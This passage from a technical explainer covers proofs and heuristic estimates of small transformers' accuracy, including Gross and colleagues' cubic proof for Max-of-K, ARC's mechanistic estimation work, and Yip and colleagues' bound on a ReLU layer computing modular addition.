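The program needs to check only two of the three orders for each token. Let $S$ be the sum of $p_i$ over the positions among the first three that hold the largest number. For a pure sequence, the numerator and denominator of $s$ are both straight-line functions of $S$, and the denominator is positive, so $s$ either never falls or never rises as $S$ grows. The worst case therefore has the 50 in the position that gets either the least attention or the most. The program evaluates both and keeps the worse result.

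The check is easy to pass in this example. If the attention score rises by 1.236 per step, a 42 gets about one 20,000th as much attention as the 50, so two of them take about 0.01% of the total. In the network the researchers studied by hand, the highest and lowest entries in a row of EVOU typically differ by about 43 logits, so the two 42s can add only about 0.004 to the lead of a wrong answer. The row for the largest number typically favours that number by at least 7 logits. The direct path could reduce this by about 5 if two entries of typical size had opposite signs, but the correct answer would still be ahead.

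The check is much harder for (49, 49, 50, 10). The 50 gets only about 63% of the attention and the two 49s share nearly all the rest, so whether the sequence passes depends on the exact entries in the row for 49.

### From checks to a count

The program sorts all lists into groups by largest number, query token and $c$, the number of free positions. In each group it tries every possible third token $t' < t_{\max}$, with $c$ copies in the worst order, and counts how many pass. Call this count $n$. Every list in the group whose free tokens all come from those $n$ must be correct, so the program certifies

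$$\binom{k-1}{c}\, n^c$$

lists. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which positions are free. If $c = 0$, the group contains a single list and there is no third token to try. The sum over all groups, divided by $v^k$, is the accuracy bound.

The group with largest number 50, query token 10 and $c = 2$ contains $3 \times 50^2 = 7{,}500$ lists, and the program covers all of them by checking only 50 third tokens in two orders each. If 48 and 49 fail and the other 48 tokens pass, the program certifies $3 \times 48^2 = 6{,}912$ lists and counts the remaining 588 as errors. The model probably answers some of those 588 correctly. In (49, 3, 50, 10), for example, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention, clearly more than in (49, 49, 50, 10). But once the pure sequence with two 49s has failed, the proof cannot certify any list in the group that contains a 49.

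Across all groups, there are 178,816 combinations of largest number, query token, third token and number of copies, about 1/94 of the number of lists.

### Getting the cost down to $v^3k^2$

Even with fewer cases, the program has to avoid heavy computation on each one. It avoids most of this by multiplying out the five matrices once, at the start. It also stores intermediate results according to what they depend on. For instance, the direct path's contribution depends only on the query token and the largest number, so the program doesn't recompute it for each possible third token.

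The choice of wrong answer is harder to handle. There are roughly $v^2$ pairs of largest number and query token, each with up to $v$ possible third tokens, so checking all $v$ wrong answers in every case would take on the order of $v^4$ steps. The program instead finds the worst wrong answer separately for the direct path and for each token in the sequence, then adds up the results. In (42, 42, 50, 10), the answer that benefits most from the 42s is probably 42, while the one that benefits most from the direct path may be 10 or some large number. No single wrong answer gets all these benefits at once, so the bound is looser, but each search now involves at most two tokens and the program can store its result. The averaging argument still works because it holds for any values of $g_t$. For $c = 0$ there is no third token, which leaves few enough cases for the program to add the paths first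 and then look for the worst answer.

The remaining cases are combinations of at most $v^2$ pairs, $k$ values of $c$ and $v$ third tokens, and each case takes about $k$ operations to compute the softmax and add up the contributions. The total grows as $v^3k^2$, which is why Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. The initial matrix multiplications don't change that growth rate as long as $d$ and $k$ are smaller than $v$.

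### The bound for four numbers

The cubic proof gives an average bound of 0.9531 across the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.0087, at about $2^{25}$ FLOPs. Certifying 95.31% of the lists by running the network on each one would take nearly as long as the full brute-force proof.

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force by the published figures, but this probably overstates the gain from understanding the network. The $2^{47}$ FLOPs given for brute force is more than eight million per list, whereas a single run of a network with 8,320 parameters should take about 70,000. Brute force could also use the five matrices, looking up and combining the entries for each list in somewhat under a thousand operations, or about $2^{34}$ for all the lists. The cubic proof is only a few hundred times shorter than that. The choice of baseline hardly matters for longer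 lists, because any form of brute force has to go through all $v^k$ lists.

The average network gets about 4.6% of lists right that the proof fails to certify, which is roughly 770,000 lists. In these lists, the largest number and the runner-up are probably close together. About 6% of all lists contain both their largest number and the number one below it, so the proof failing on most of those would explain the gap. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a heuristic estimate that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimate is much closer to the true accuracy but comes with no guarantee.

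The cubic proof uses little of the explanation. It depends on the split into paths, and it gives a good bound because position hardly matters. But the program reads every entry of EQKE and EVOU, so the proof doesn't rely on attention rising with token size or on EQKE being nearly rank one. The same program would also certify a network with a different attention pattern, as long as that pattern put enough weight on the largest number.

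### Longer lists

Gross and colleagues also trained 604 networks for longer lists or a larger vocabulary, 151 for each setting, and applied the same proof. The accuracies are sampled estimates, and the compute figures for brute force are projections.

| Numbers in list | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Cubic FLOPs | Brute-force FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.9992 | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{47}$ |
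| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 | 0.941 | $2^{26}$ | $2^{54}$ |
| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 | 0.914 | $2^{28}$ | $2^{86}$ |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 | 0.882 | $2^{31}$ | $2^{96}$ |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.884 | $2^{29}$ | $2^{148}$ |

For twenty numbers, brute force would need about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and still guarantees an accuracy of 0.884 on average. This is the clearest evidence in the 2024 work that a proof about a trained network can cover a set of inputs far too large to enumerate. Extending the proof to twenty numbers required no new mathematics because the argument does not depend on $k$ being 4.

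The bound gets looser as the lists get longer, while the estimated accuracy hardly changes. One reason is that close runners-up become more common. The share of lists that contain both their largest number and the number just below it is almost exactly $1 - (63/64)^k$, which rises from 6% for four numbers to 27% for twenty. Pure sequences also become a harsher test. If a list of twenty numbers ends in 10 and contains one 50 and one 49, the program tests it using a sequence with eighteen 49s. With the slope measured in the four-number networks, the 50 would get only about 16% of the attention in that sequence. The bound of 0.884 implies that many lists with a close runner-up pass anyway, so the longer-list networks may well have learned a steeper slope.

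Close runners-up can't fully explain the bounds. With ten numbers, the two largest are adjacent about half as often with a vocabulary of 128 as with 64, yet the bound is lower (0.882 against 0.914). Perhaps the networks with the larger vocabulary separate neighbouring numbers less sharply, so that third tokens two or three below the maximum also fail.

Doubling the vocabulary from 64 to 128 multiplies the computation the cubic proof requires by eight, as the formula predicts. For the computation to grow more slowly, a proof must avoid examining every combination of three tokens, which requires using the nearly rank-one structure of EQKE that the cubic proof does not use.

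## Why small error terms add up to useless bounds

A program can use the nearly rank-one structure of EQKE by keeping the leading component and replacing the rest with a bound on how much it could reduce the network's performance. The rest is small and has almost no effect in the trained networks, but proving this with little compute is hard.

Suppose we add 1,024 independent errors, each of size $\varepsilon$ and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their variances add, so the total is typically around $\sqrt{1024}\,\varepsilon = 32\varepsilon$ in size, and it exceeds $160\varepsilon$ less than once in a million tries. A proof that uses only the size of the errors must allow for all of them having the same sign, so its bound is $1{,}024\varepsilon$.

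Matrix products contain many such sums. Each entry in a product of three matrices of width 32 is a sum of $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ terms. With four matrices there are 32,768 terms, and the worst case is 181 times the typical sum. Each further matrix multiplies this ratio by $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7. The terms share factors, so they aren't fully independent, but if the matrix entries are independent and average zero, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances still add. Gross and colleagues identify the compounding of structureless noise, meaning small parts of the weights with no known pattern, as a key obstacle to short proofs.

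### The remainder of EQKE

EQKE is the product of four matrices: $E_q$, $Q$, $K^\top$ and $\bar{E}^\top$. In the network they studied by hand, Gross and colleagues split two rank-one pieces off each embedding matrix and one off each of $Q$ and $K$. The product then expands into $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 36$ terms. Thirty-five of them contain a rank-one piece, so they take little compute to evaluate exactly. The program has to bound the remaining term, which is the product of the four leftover matrices.

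Each row of this remainder corresponds to one query token, so the largest entry in a row minus the smallest is the most the remainder can shift one token's attention score relative to another's. The maximum over all rows is just under 1.85. Increasing a token's size by 1 raises its attention score by about 7 before the division by $\sqrt{d}$ (that is, $1.236 \times \sqrt{32}$). The remainder can cancel only about a quarter of that increase, so it can't make the head attend more to a smaller number than to a larger one.

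To find the figure of 1.85, the program has to multiply out all four leftovers. A cheaper method multiplies out only some of them, which leaves two matrices $A$ and $B$, and uses

$$(AB)_{ri} - (AB)_{rj} = \sum_m A_{rm}\,(B_{mi} - B_{mj}) \;\le\; \sum_m |A_{rm}| \Big(\max_{i} B_{mi} - \min_{j} B_{mj}\Big)$$

The program computes the range of each row of $B$ once and reuses it for every row of $A$. The inequality is loose because it uses the worst pair of tokens for each $m$ separately, while the real product has the same pair for every $m$. This method gives a bound of 7.94, or 5.67 if the researchers first remove the two strongest components from all four factors.

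The program can avoid computing even the partial product by applying the inequality one factor at a time. This discards all the signs in the first three matrices, and the bound rises to about 97, more than fifty times the true value.

The researchers also tried two standard measures of matrix size. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ limits any row difference to $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_1$. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is at least $\sigma_1$ and takes only one pass over the matrix to compute. The last column below shows how large a lead in token size each bound could cancel.

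| How the program bounds the remainder | Cost grows as | Bound on row difference | Lead it could cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four factors | $v^2d$ | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some factors, then use row ranges | $vd^2$ | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the whole remainder | $vd^2$ | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | $vd^2$ | 43 | 6 |
| Row ranges, factor by factor | $vd$ | 97 | 14 |
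| Product of the four Frobenius norms | $vd$ | 2,732 | 390 |

No two tokens differ by more than 63, so the last bound is useless. With the bound of 97, the program can verify that the head attends more to the largest number than to the others only if that number is at least 15 above every smaller number in the list. That is true of about 37% of random lists. Switching from partial products to the factor-by-factor method lowered the accuracy bound for this network from 0.635 to 0.293. (Both proofs also approximate the direct path.) The average over all 151 networks fell from 0.60 to 0.28.

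When the program bounds the leftover part of the direct path, EU, with singular values alone, the average accuracy bound is 0.00000338, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. These are probably lists that repeat one number four times, which the program checks without using the singular-value bound.

Remainders cause only part of the loss. Even if the program multiplies out EQKE in full, proofs that avoid examining every combination of three tokens reach an average bound of only 0.702, compared with 0.953 for the cubic proof. These faster proofs find the worst case for each part of the network separately, even when two parts depend on the same token.

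Suppose one part contributes $k(y)$ and another contributes $-k(y)$, where $k$ ranges from 0 to 10. The sum is always zero, but adding the separate minimums gives $-10$. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average effect of the shared token from one part to the other before they look for minimums. Without this step, the bound would fall from 0.702 to 0.349.

The step works because the researchers can identify something the two parts have in common. When they tried the same idea on the remainder of EQKE, the bound fell only from 5.67 to 5.66, because they had already removed nearly everything the rows had in common.

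### Why not multiply out the matrices?

Multiplying the matrices together keeps the signs of the terms, so positive and negative terms cancel without a separate proof that they do. But the computation grows as $v^2d$, because the result has an entry for every pair of tokens. The factor-by-factor method grows only as $vd$, in proportion to the size of the embedding matrices.

For the Max-of-K networks, the more efficient methods save almost no computation. The proofs that avoid three-token combinations all take $2^{21}$ or $2^{22}$ FLOPs, rounded to the nearest power of two, however they treat the remainder. The program still has to multiply out EVOU, because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound it, so the computation for any complete proof grows at least as fast as $v^2d$. The savings would appear only in larger networks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and vectors of width 4,096,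 multiplying out the four factors takes about $10^{13}$ multiplications, over 20,000 times as many as the factor-by-factor method.

Filan asked Gross what was wrong with multiplying the matrices, since that still takes far less computation than running the network on every input. Gross agreed that it "isn't that bad", even for large networks, but said the problem arises when there is a nonlinear layer between the matrices. A layer of 32 ReLUs can zero its entries in up to $2^{32}$ patterns, and each pattern gives a different product. Working through them all could take as much computation as running the network on every input. The Max-of-K networks don't have this problem, so the bound of 97 is mainly a warning about networks in which multiplying everything out is impossible.

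### Proving that there is no pattern

Someone who wants a bound close to 1.85 without doing the multiplication has to show that the four leftovers don't line up in a harmful way. That means proving that structure is absent, which is hard even in pure mathematics. ARC gives the digits of π as an example. They look random, and mathematicians expect each digit to appear a tenth of the time in the long run, but nobody has proved it.

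Gross's example uses random vectors in a high-dimensional space. Networks store many features as directions in the same space, and two features interfere if the dot product of their directions is far from zero. Suppose there are 2,048 random vectors of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions. A typical dot product is about $1/32$, and the largest is probably around 0.16. But certifying the largest requires computing the dot product of every pair, about 2.1 million in total, because the vectors in any unchecked pair might be identical. Gross told Filan that a faster method would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

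Proving that interference is small is much easier if somebody chooses the vectors systematically. For example, one can combine the 1,024 coordinate directions with 1,024 vectors whose entries are all $\pm 1/32$, with signs from a standard formula that makes these vectors perpendicular to one another. Any two of the 2,048 vectors are then either perpendicular or have a dot product of $\pm 1/32$, and the proof takes a few lines. The vectors interfere no more than random ones typically do.

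Gross and colleagues know of no upper bound on a matrix's largest singular value that is both tighter than the Frobenius norm and always faster to verify than a full decomposition. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up across layers.

### Replacing the remainder with random numbers

Gross and colleagues tested whether the remainder behaves like noise by replacing the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values and measuring the largest row difference of the product. Over 100 trials, this difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The result was nearly the same whether they drew the values from the matrices' own entries or from a normal distribution.

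The actual value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainder isn't purely random. The researchers noticed that its errors are larger for larger query and key tokens. They suggest this is because, when the largest number in a training list is high, the second largest is usually further below it, so a little noise in attention matters less and training removes less of it.

The bound of 97 is loose because of the factor-by-factor method, not because of this pattern. The method uses almost nothing but the absolute values of a matrix's entries, which shuffling leaves unchanged, so it should give a similarly bad bound for pure noise.

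The test doesn't prove anything about the original network, since a network with random leftovers is a different network. It also covers only one of the 151 networks. The exact row difference averages 1.99 across all 151, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some probably have more of a pattern than others.

Gross has also reported very preliminary evidence from other toy networks, including some that perform modular addition. Bounds calculated with randomised noise fell steeply as the proofs got shorter, much as the proven bounds did. If this result holds up, there are fairly few cases in which the leftover part is truly structureless and the strictness of proof is the only obstacle. In the other cases, the explanation itself leaves out too much.

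### Heuristic explanations

ARC thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. It argues that a proof has to account for every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those that have nothing to do with how the network gets its answers. Each interaction adds an error term that needs a worst-case bound. Understanding the main algorithm better doesn't remove these error terms.

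ARC proposes to replace proofs with heuristic explanations. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess made by assuming there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. For example, the best guess for the digits of π is that a tenth of them are 0, and this guess would change if someone found a pattern. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure instead of allowing for every structure that might exist.

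The remainder of EQKE shows how much this can help. The Frobenius norms of the four leftover matrices multiply to 1,932, which is a valid upper limit on the norm of their product. Now assume instead that the entries are independent random numbers that average zero. The norm of the product should then be about

$$\frac{1932}{\sqrt{32^3}} \approx 10.7$$

The measured norm is about 12. The estimate is about 11% too low and the guaranteed limit is about 160 times too high, although both use the same four numbers. The estimate is low because the assumption is slightly wrong, as the test with random entries also showed.

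Gross is less pessimistic about proofs. He told Filan he hadn't yet hit anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling them up. He also sees a way to combine the two approaches by proving what one can about the structured parts of a network and using sampling or a heuristic argument for the rest.

Filan suggested computing a random selection of entries in the remainder. If at least 1% of the entries were above some threshold, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. In Max-of-K with four numbers, the last position attends to three others, so a 1% share of bad entries could affect at most about 3% of lists. (The program would check separately how each token attends to itself.)

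For the toy networks, this takes more computation than multiplying everything out, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 and width 4,096, it takes about a thousand times less. The resulting bound would hold with 95% confidence. Gross liked the idea and was looking for a collaborator, but he hadn't worked out what bounds it would give.

### An estimate for the Max-of-K network

ARC originally defined a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) wrote an actual one for a network with the same architecture as those in the 2024 proofs. This network takes ten numbers as input instead of four, and the ten are always distinct. Wu estimates soft accuracy, the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer.

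For each possible largest number and each possible last number, the estimator uses EQKE and EQKP to find the distribution of attention scores, both for the largest number and for a randomly chosen other number. It divides each distribution into ten equally likely parts and stores the average of each part.

The estimator treats the scores of the nine smaller numbers as independent when it converts scores to attention weights. It then estimates the distribution of every logit, treating the contributions of the largest number, the smaller numbers and the direct path as independent too. It uses these distributions to calculate the average probability of the correct answer. None of the independence assumptions is exactly true. For instance, the last number affects both the attention weights and the direct path.

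For a network trained well past the point of high accuracy, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. The cubic proof guarantees only 0.914 on average for lists of ten numbers, although this is a bound on ordinary accuracy, and the lists may contain repeats.

A nearly perfect network is an easy test, because an estimator that overlooks most sources of error will still give an answer close to 1. So Wu also made 100 damaged copies by adding random noise to every parameter. The estimate for these copies averaged about 2.5 percentage points too high. Using more than ten values per distribution consistently lowered the estimate, perhaps because averaging over a tenth of the cases hides the worst ones.

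The estimator takes about three seconds, but it begins by multiplying out the matrices that the shortest proofs try to avoid multiplying out. The computation this requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size if the width grows in proportion.

### Estimating outputs from weights alone

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as running it on random inputs would. ARC's *Competing with sampling* requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", a term with no formal definition. Roughly, it means that the algorithm deduces the estimate from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

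Suppose a network takes $n$-bit inputs, a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for the untested inputs unless an explanation of the pattern supports a higher one.

The main motivation is rare failures. ARC considers a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The catastrophe then has probability $10^{-18}$, so one would have to run the network about $10^{18}$ times to see it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

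By 2026 ARC had a result for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of ordinary layers, such as ReLU layers, without attention. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over normally distributed inputs. The algorithm starts with the means, variances and covariances of the input variables, along with measures of how larger groups of them vary together. It then approximates how each layer changes these statistics, without running the network on any input.

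Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$, where $n$ is now the width of the network. ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling using less than a hundredth of the FLOPs, though it often took longer to run because the code was unoptimised. The advantage was even greater for rare events. With about as many FLOPs as $N$ runs of the network, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%.

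This is real progress on nonlinear layers, where the proofs work least well. But the method assumes no structure, so random weights are its ideal case. Training creates specific relationships among many neurons at once, and ARC acknowledges that the current algorithm would miss them. ARC plans to give the algorithm "advice" about which relationships to track, and to update it as training proceeds.

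In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its members writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag." ARC's closest result by late 2025 was partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

There is also some evidence from trained language models. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, described his team's comparison of methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers. Methods that model the distribution of internal activations did better than plain sampling. The best method was importance sampling, which still involves running the network. It looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely, runs the network on those, and corrects for having chosen them.

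### What an estimate does not guarantee

Unlike an accuracy bound, an estimate of accuracy can be too high, and the estimates for the damaged Max-of-K networks usually were. Overestimates are the dangerous kind of error when deciding whether a system is safe to use.

The error can also be very large. In the example with three conditions, the estimate of $10^{-18}$ is correct only if they are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is $10^{-6}$, a trillion times higher. Without a proof of independence, $10^{-6}$ is also the best upper bound available from the three separate probabilities. This bound is valid whether or not the conditions are independent, although it is useless if they are.

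ARC accepts that an estimate can be badly wrong when its assumptions fail, but argues that such a failure must have a structural reason and that explaining that reason would correct the estimate. That may well be true, but it helps only if somebody finds the explanation. Someone using the estimate has no sure way to tell whether the search for structure was thorough enough.

The same problem affects the use of proofs to grade explanations. An automated system could push a heuristic estimate, though not a proven bound, above the true accuracy by pointing out only the structure that suggests high accuracy. Wu was not worried about this for the Max-of-K estimator, which has few adjustable parts, and ARC's surprise accounting counts an explanation's free parameters against it. However, the 2025 version of ARC's plan relies on the process that produces explanations being accurate on average over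 the randomness of training, and doesn't require the estimator to be able to check the explanation it receives.

### Training the noise away

Another option is to keep the standard of proof and change the network. Gross told Filan in 2025 that he was advising projects on fine-tuning networks to suppress useless noise, with the aim of making short proofs possible.

For the remainder of EQKE, a modest reduction would be enough. The factor-by-factor bound multiplies four leftovers, so if fine-tuning halved the entries in each one, the bound would fall by a factor of 16, from 97 to about 6. That is close to what the program now gets from partial products. Fine-tuning also seems unlikely to hurt this network, since Gross thinks that keeping only the rank-one part of the attention circuit improves its performance.

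In larger networks, much of what appears as noise in one circuit is probably another circuit's computation, so fine-tuning can't reduce it to zero without damaging that other circuit. Gross suggested rearranging the network so that circuits systematically avoid interfering with each other, as in the example with 2,048 vectors, rather than doing so by luck. He described this as a direction for research and did not give a method for doing it in a trained network.

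In both cases the guarantee would apply to the modified network, not the original. That is enough if the modified network performs as well and people use it instead. But the guarantee would not settle whether the original was safe, and it would be weaker evidence about how the original worked, since fine-tuning may change the algorithm as well as the noise.

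## Proving a bound for a nonlinear layer: modular addition

The Max-of-K networks have no ReLU layer, so a program can always avoid a loose bound by multiplying their matrices together. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with a ReLU layer. They regard such layers as the main bottleneck in compressing small transformers.

The network adds two numbers modulo 59, which means it keeps the remainder after dividing their sum by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. In earlier interpretability work on this task, Nanda and colleagues described the signals that enter and leave the ReLU layer, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm that such networks can use. Both groups ran the layer on every pair of numbers and looked at the results, but neither explained how the layer turns its input into its output.

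Running the layer on all $59^2 = 3{,}481$ pairs takes about 456 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do easily, but this is a brute-force proof. Yip and colleagues wanted a bound that could be checked in time proportional to the number of weights in the layer, about 131,000. A checker can't do much better than that, since it has to read each weight at least once.

### The pizza algorithm

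The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the point $(\cos \omega a, \sin \omega a)$, where $\omega = 2\pi m/59$ and the whole number $m$ is the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. At frequency 12, adding 1 to a number moves its point 12/59 of the way round.

One way to add two numbers is to add their angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It requires multiplying the coordinates of one point by those of the other. The pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points instead, and a network whose attention is fixed at one half for each number does this automatically:

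$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos \omega a + \cos \omega b,\ \sin \omega a + \sin \omega b\big) = \cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The direction of the average point encodes half the sum, so the network must double the angle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 11 and 4 are at 330° and 120°. Their average lies in the direction of 45°, and doubling gives 90°, which is 3 o'clock. This is correct because 11 + 4 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. Half the sum of the two angles is 225°, but the point lies in the opposite direction because the factor in front is negative. The answer is the same either way, since doubling 225° gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°.

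The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by how well its angle matches the doubled angle. One frequency contributes

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

to the logit of $c$, and this is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. (The name comes from the way the possible answers divide the disc into slices.)

The algorithm fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, 12 and 6 average to the centre, and so do 1 and 7, although the two pairs have different sums. No two of 59 equally spaced points are exactly opposite, but the first factor can still fall to 0.027. Even when that factor is 1, the best wrong answer under a single frequency has 99.4% of the right answer's score.

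Networks deal with both problems by using several frequencies. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If these had equal weight and the first factor were always 1, the right answer would score 4 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 1.9. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the embedding of a similar network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%.

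### What each neuron contributes

Yip and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random seeds. Each used vectors of width 128 and had 512 neurons in its ReLU layer, where a neuron is one entry of the vector to which the layer applies the ReLU. Training used 80% of the pairs and continued until the network got every pair right.

In the main network, nearly every neuron works at one frequency. For most neurons, that frequency explains more than 96% of the variation in the input and more than 98% of the variation in the output weights. Each neuron $i$ also has its own phase $\varphi_i$, an offset that determines where on the circle it responds most strongly. Up to a scale factor, it receives

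$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(\omega a + \varphi_i) + \cos(\omega b + \varphi_i)\big] = \cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2} + \varphi_i\Big)$$

After the ReLU, the neuron affects the logit of $c$ in proportion to $\cos(\omega c + \psi_i)$, and the output phase $\psi_i$ is almost exactly $2\varphi_i$. At frequency 12, a linear fit between the two phases has an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.99.

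The factor that depends on $a - b$ is the same for every neuron at a given frequency, so one can move its size outside the ReLU. Write $u = \omega(a+b)/2$, and let $w_i$ be the neuron's overall weight. The neurons at this frequency then contribute

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right| \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm\cos(u + \varphi_i)\big) \cos(\omega c + 2\varphi_i)$$

where the sign is that of the factor outside.

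Examining the neurons one at a time reveals little. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the work, argues against the usual picture of neurons as switches that detect features. The neurons in this network together produce a continuous quantity, so the explanation has to be about their sum.

### Why the sum gives the right answer

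The phases are spread all round the circle. With infinitely many neurons, evenly spread, the sum would become an integral over $\varphi$:

$$I = \int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(u+\varphi)\big)\cos(2\varphi + \omega c)\, d\varphi$$

To evaluate it, substitute $\theta = u + \varphi$. The second cosine becomes $\cos(2\theta + \omega c - 2u)$, and since everything repeats after a full turn, the limits can stay the same. Expanding that cosine gives

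$$I = \cos(2u - \omega c)\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\cos 2\theta\, d\theta \;+\; \sin(2u - \omega c)\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)\sin 2\theta\, d\theta$$

The second integral is zero, because its integrand takes opposite values at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. In the first, the ReLU removes the half of the circle where $\cos\theta$ is negative, which leaves

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \cos\theta\cos 2\theta\, d\theta = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} (\cos\theta + \cos 3\theta)\, d\theta = \frac{1}{2}\Big(2 - \frac{2}{3}\Big) = \frac{2}{3}$$

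Hence $I = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2u - \omega c) = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is the score the pizza algorithm needs. A minus sign inside the ReLU shifts $\theta$ by half a turn, which leaves $\cos 2\theta$, and therefore the result, unchanged.

The derivation also explains how the layer doubles the angle. The ReLU cuts off the lower half of a cosine wave, which introduces a component that repeats twice per turn. The output weights have doubled phases, so they pick out that component. Without the ReLU, the layer would output zero, because $\cos\theta\cos 2\theta$ integrates to zero over the full circle.

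He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a result consistent with this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value $|x|$ but fell to 4.1%, about chance level, with $x$ itself.

### Bounding the gap between the sum and the integral

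A trained network has finitely many neurons, and their phases aren't evenly spaced. At frequency 12 in the main network, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons. The proof has to bound how far the sum over these neurons can be from the integral.

Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU into two halves, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$. The $x/2$ half integrates to zero, so an error relative to its integral is undefined. They treat it separately as a linear part that a program can summarise in a table, and bound only the $|x|/2$ half.

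Then they sort the neurons by phase and give each one a rectangle. Its height is the value of

$$h(\varphi) = |\cos(u+\varphi)|\cos(2\varphi + \omega c)$$

at the neuron's phase, and its width is proportional to the neuron's weight. The total area of the rectangles is the network's sum, and the area under the curve is the integral. The slope of $h$ is never steeper than 2. So if a rectangle stretches from $v_{i-1}$ to $v_i$, the curve above a point $x$ differs from the rectangle's height by at most $2|x - \varphi_i|$, and the total error is at most

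$$\sum_i \int_{v_{i-1}}^{v_i} 2\,|x - \varphi_i|\, dx$$

Nothing in this expression depends on $a$, $b$ or $c$. One pass over the neurons therefore covers all 3,481 inputs and all 59 logits.

A second error arises because $\psi_i$ is not exactly $2\varphi_i$. A cosine changes no faster than its angle, so this adds at most $\sum_i w_i |\psi_i - 2\varphi_i|$.

The researchers tighten the bound in two ways. The first rectangle can start anywhere on the circle, so they choose the starting point that gives the lowest bound. Since $h$ repeats after half a turn, they also overlay the two halves of the circle, which makes the rectangles half as wide. For frequency 12, this second step lowers the bound from 86% to 70% of the integral's average size.

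| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proven bound on the error | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |
| Share from the rectangles | 54% | 40% | 47% | 40% |
| Share from mismatched phases | 16% | 8% | 7% | 7% |

All figures are relative to the average size of the integral, and the shares don't always add up exactly because of rounding. The measured errors were computed by brute force. Guessing that the layer's output is zero, which requires no knowledge of the layer, would give an error of 100%, so all four bounds are informative, but they are 11 to 16 times larger than the measured errors.

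Splitting the ReLU makes the bounds much tighter. When the researchers applied the same method to the whole ReLU, the bounds came to about 131%, 88%, 95% and 81%, and the first, for frequency 12, was vacuous. These bounds are looser because the integral is only half as large without the split, while the bound on the error hardly falls.

The explanation holds for most of the other networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron has the same main frequency at its input and its output. The other 51 were excluded, although 27 of them had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. The 100 networks have 358 frequencies in total, and for 295 of these (82%) the measured errors were all below 0.1, compared with an average integral of 0.85. The median bound for those 295 was 0.40, or 47% of the average integral.

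### Why the bound is so loose

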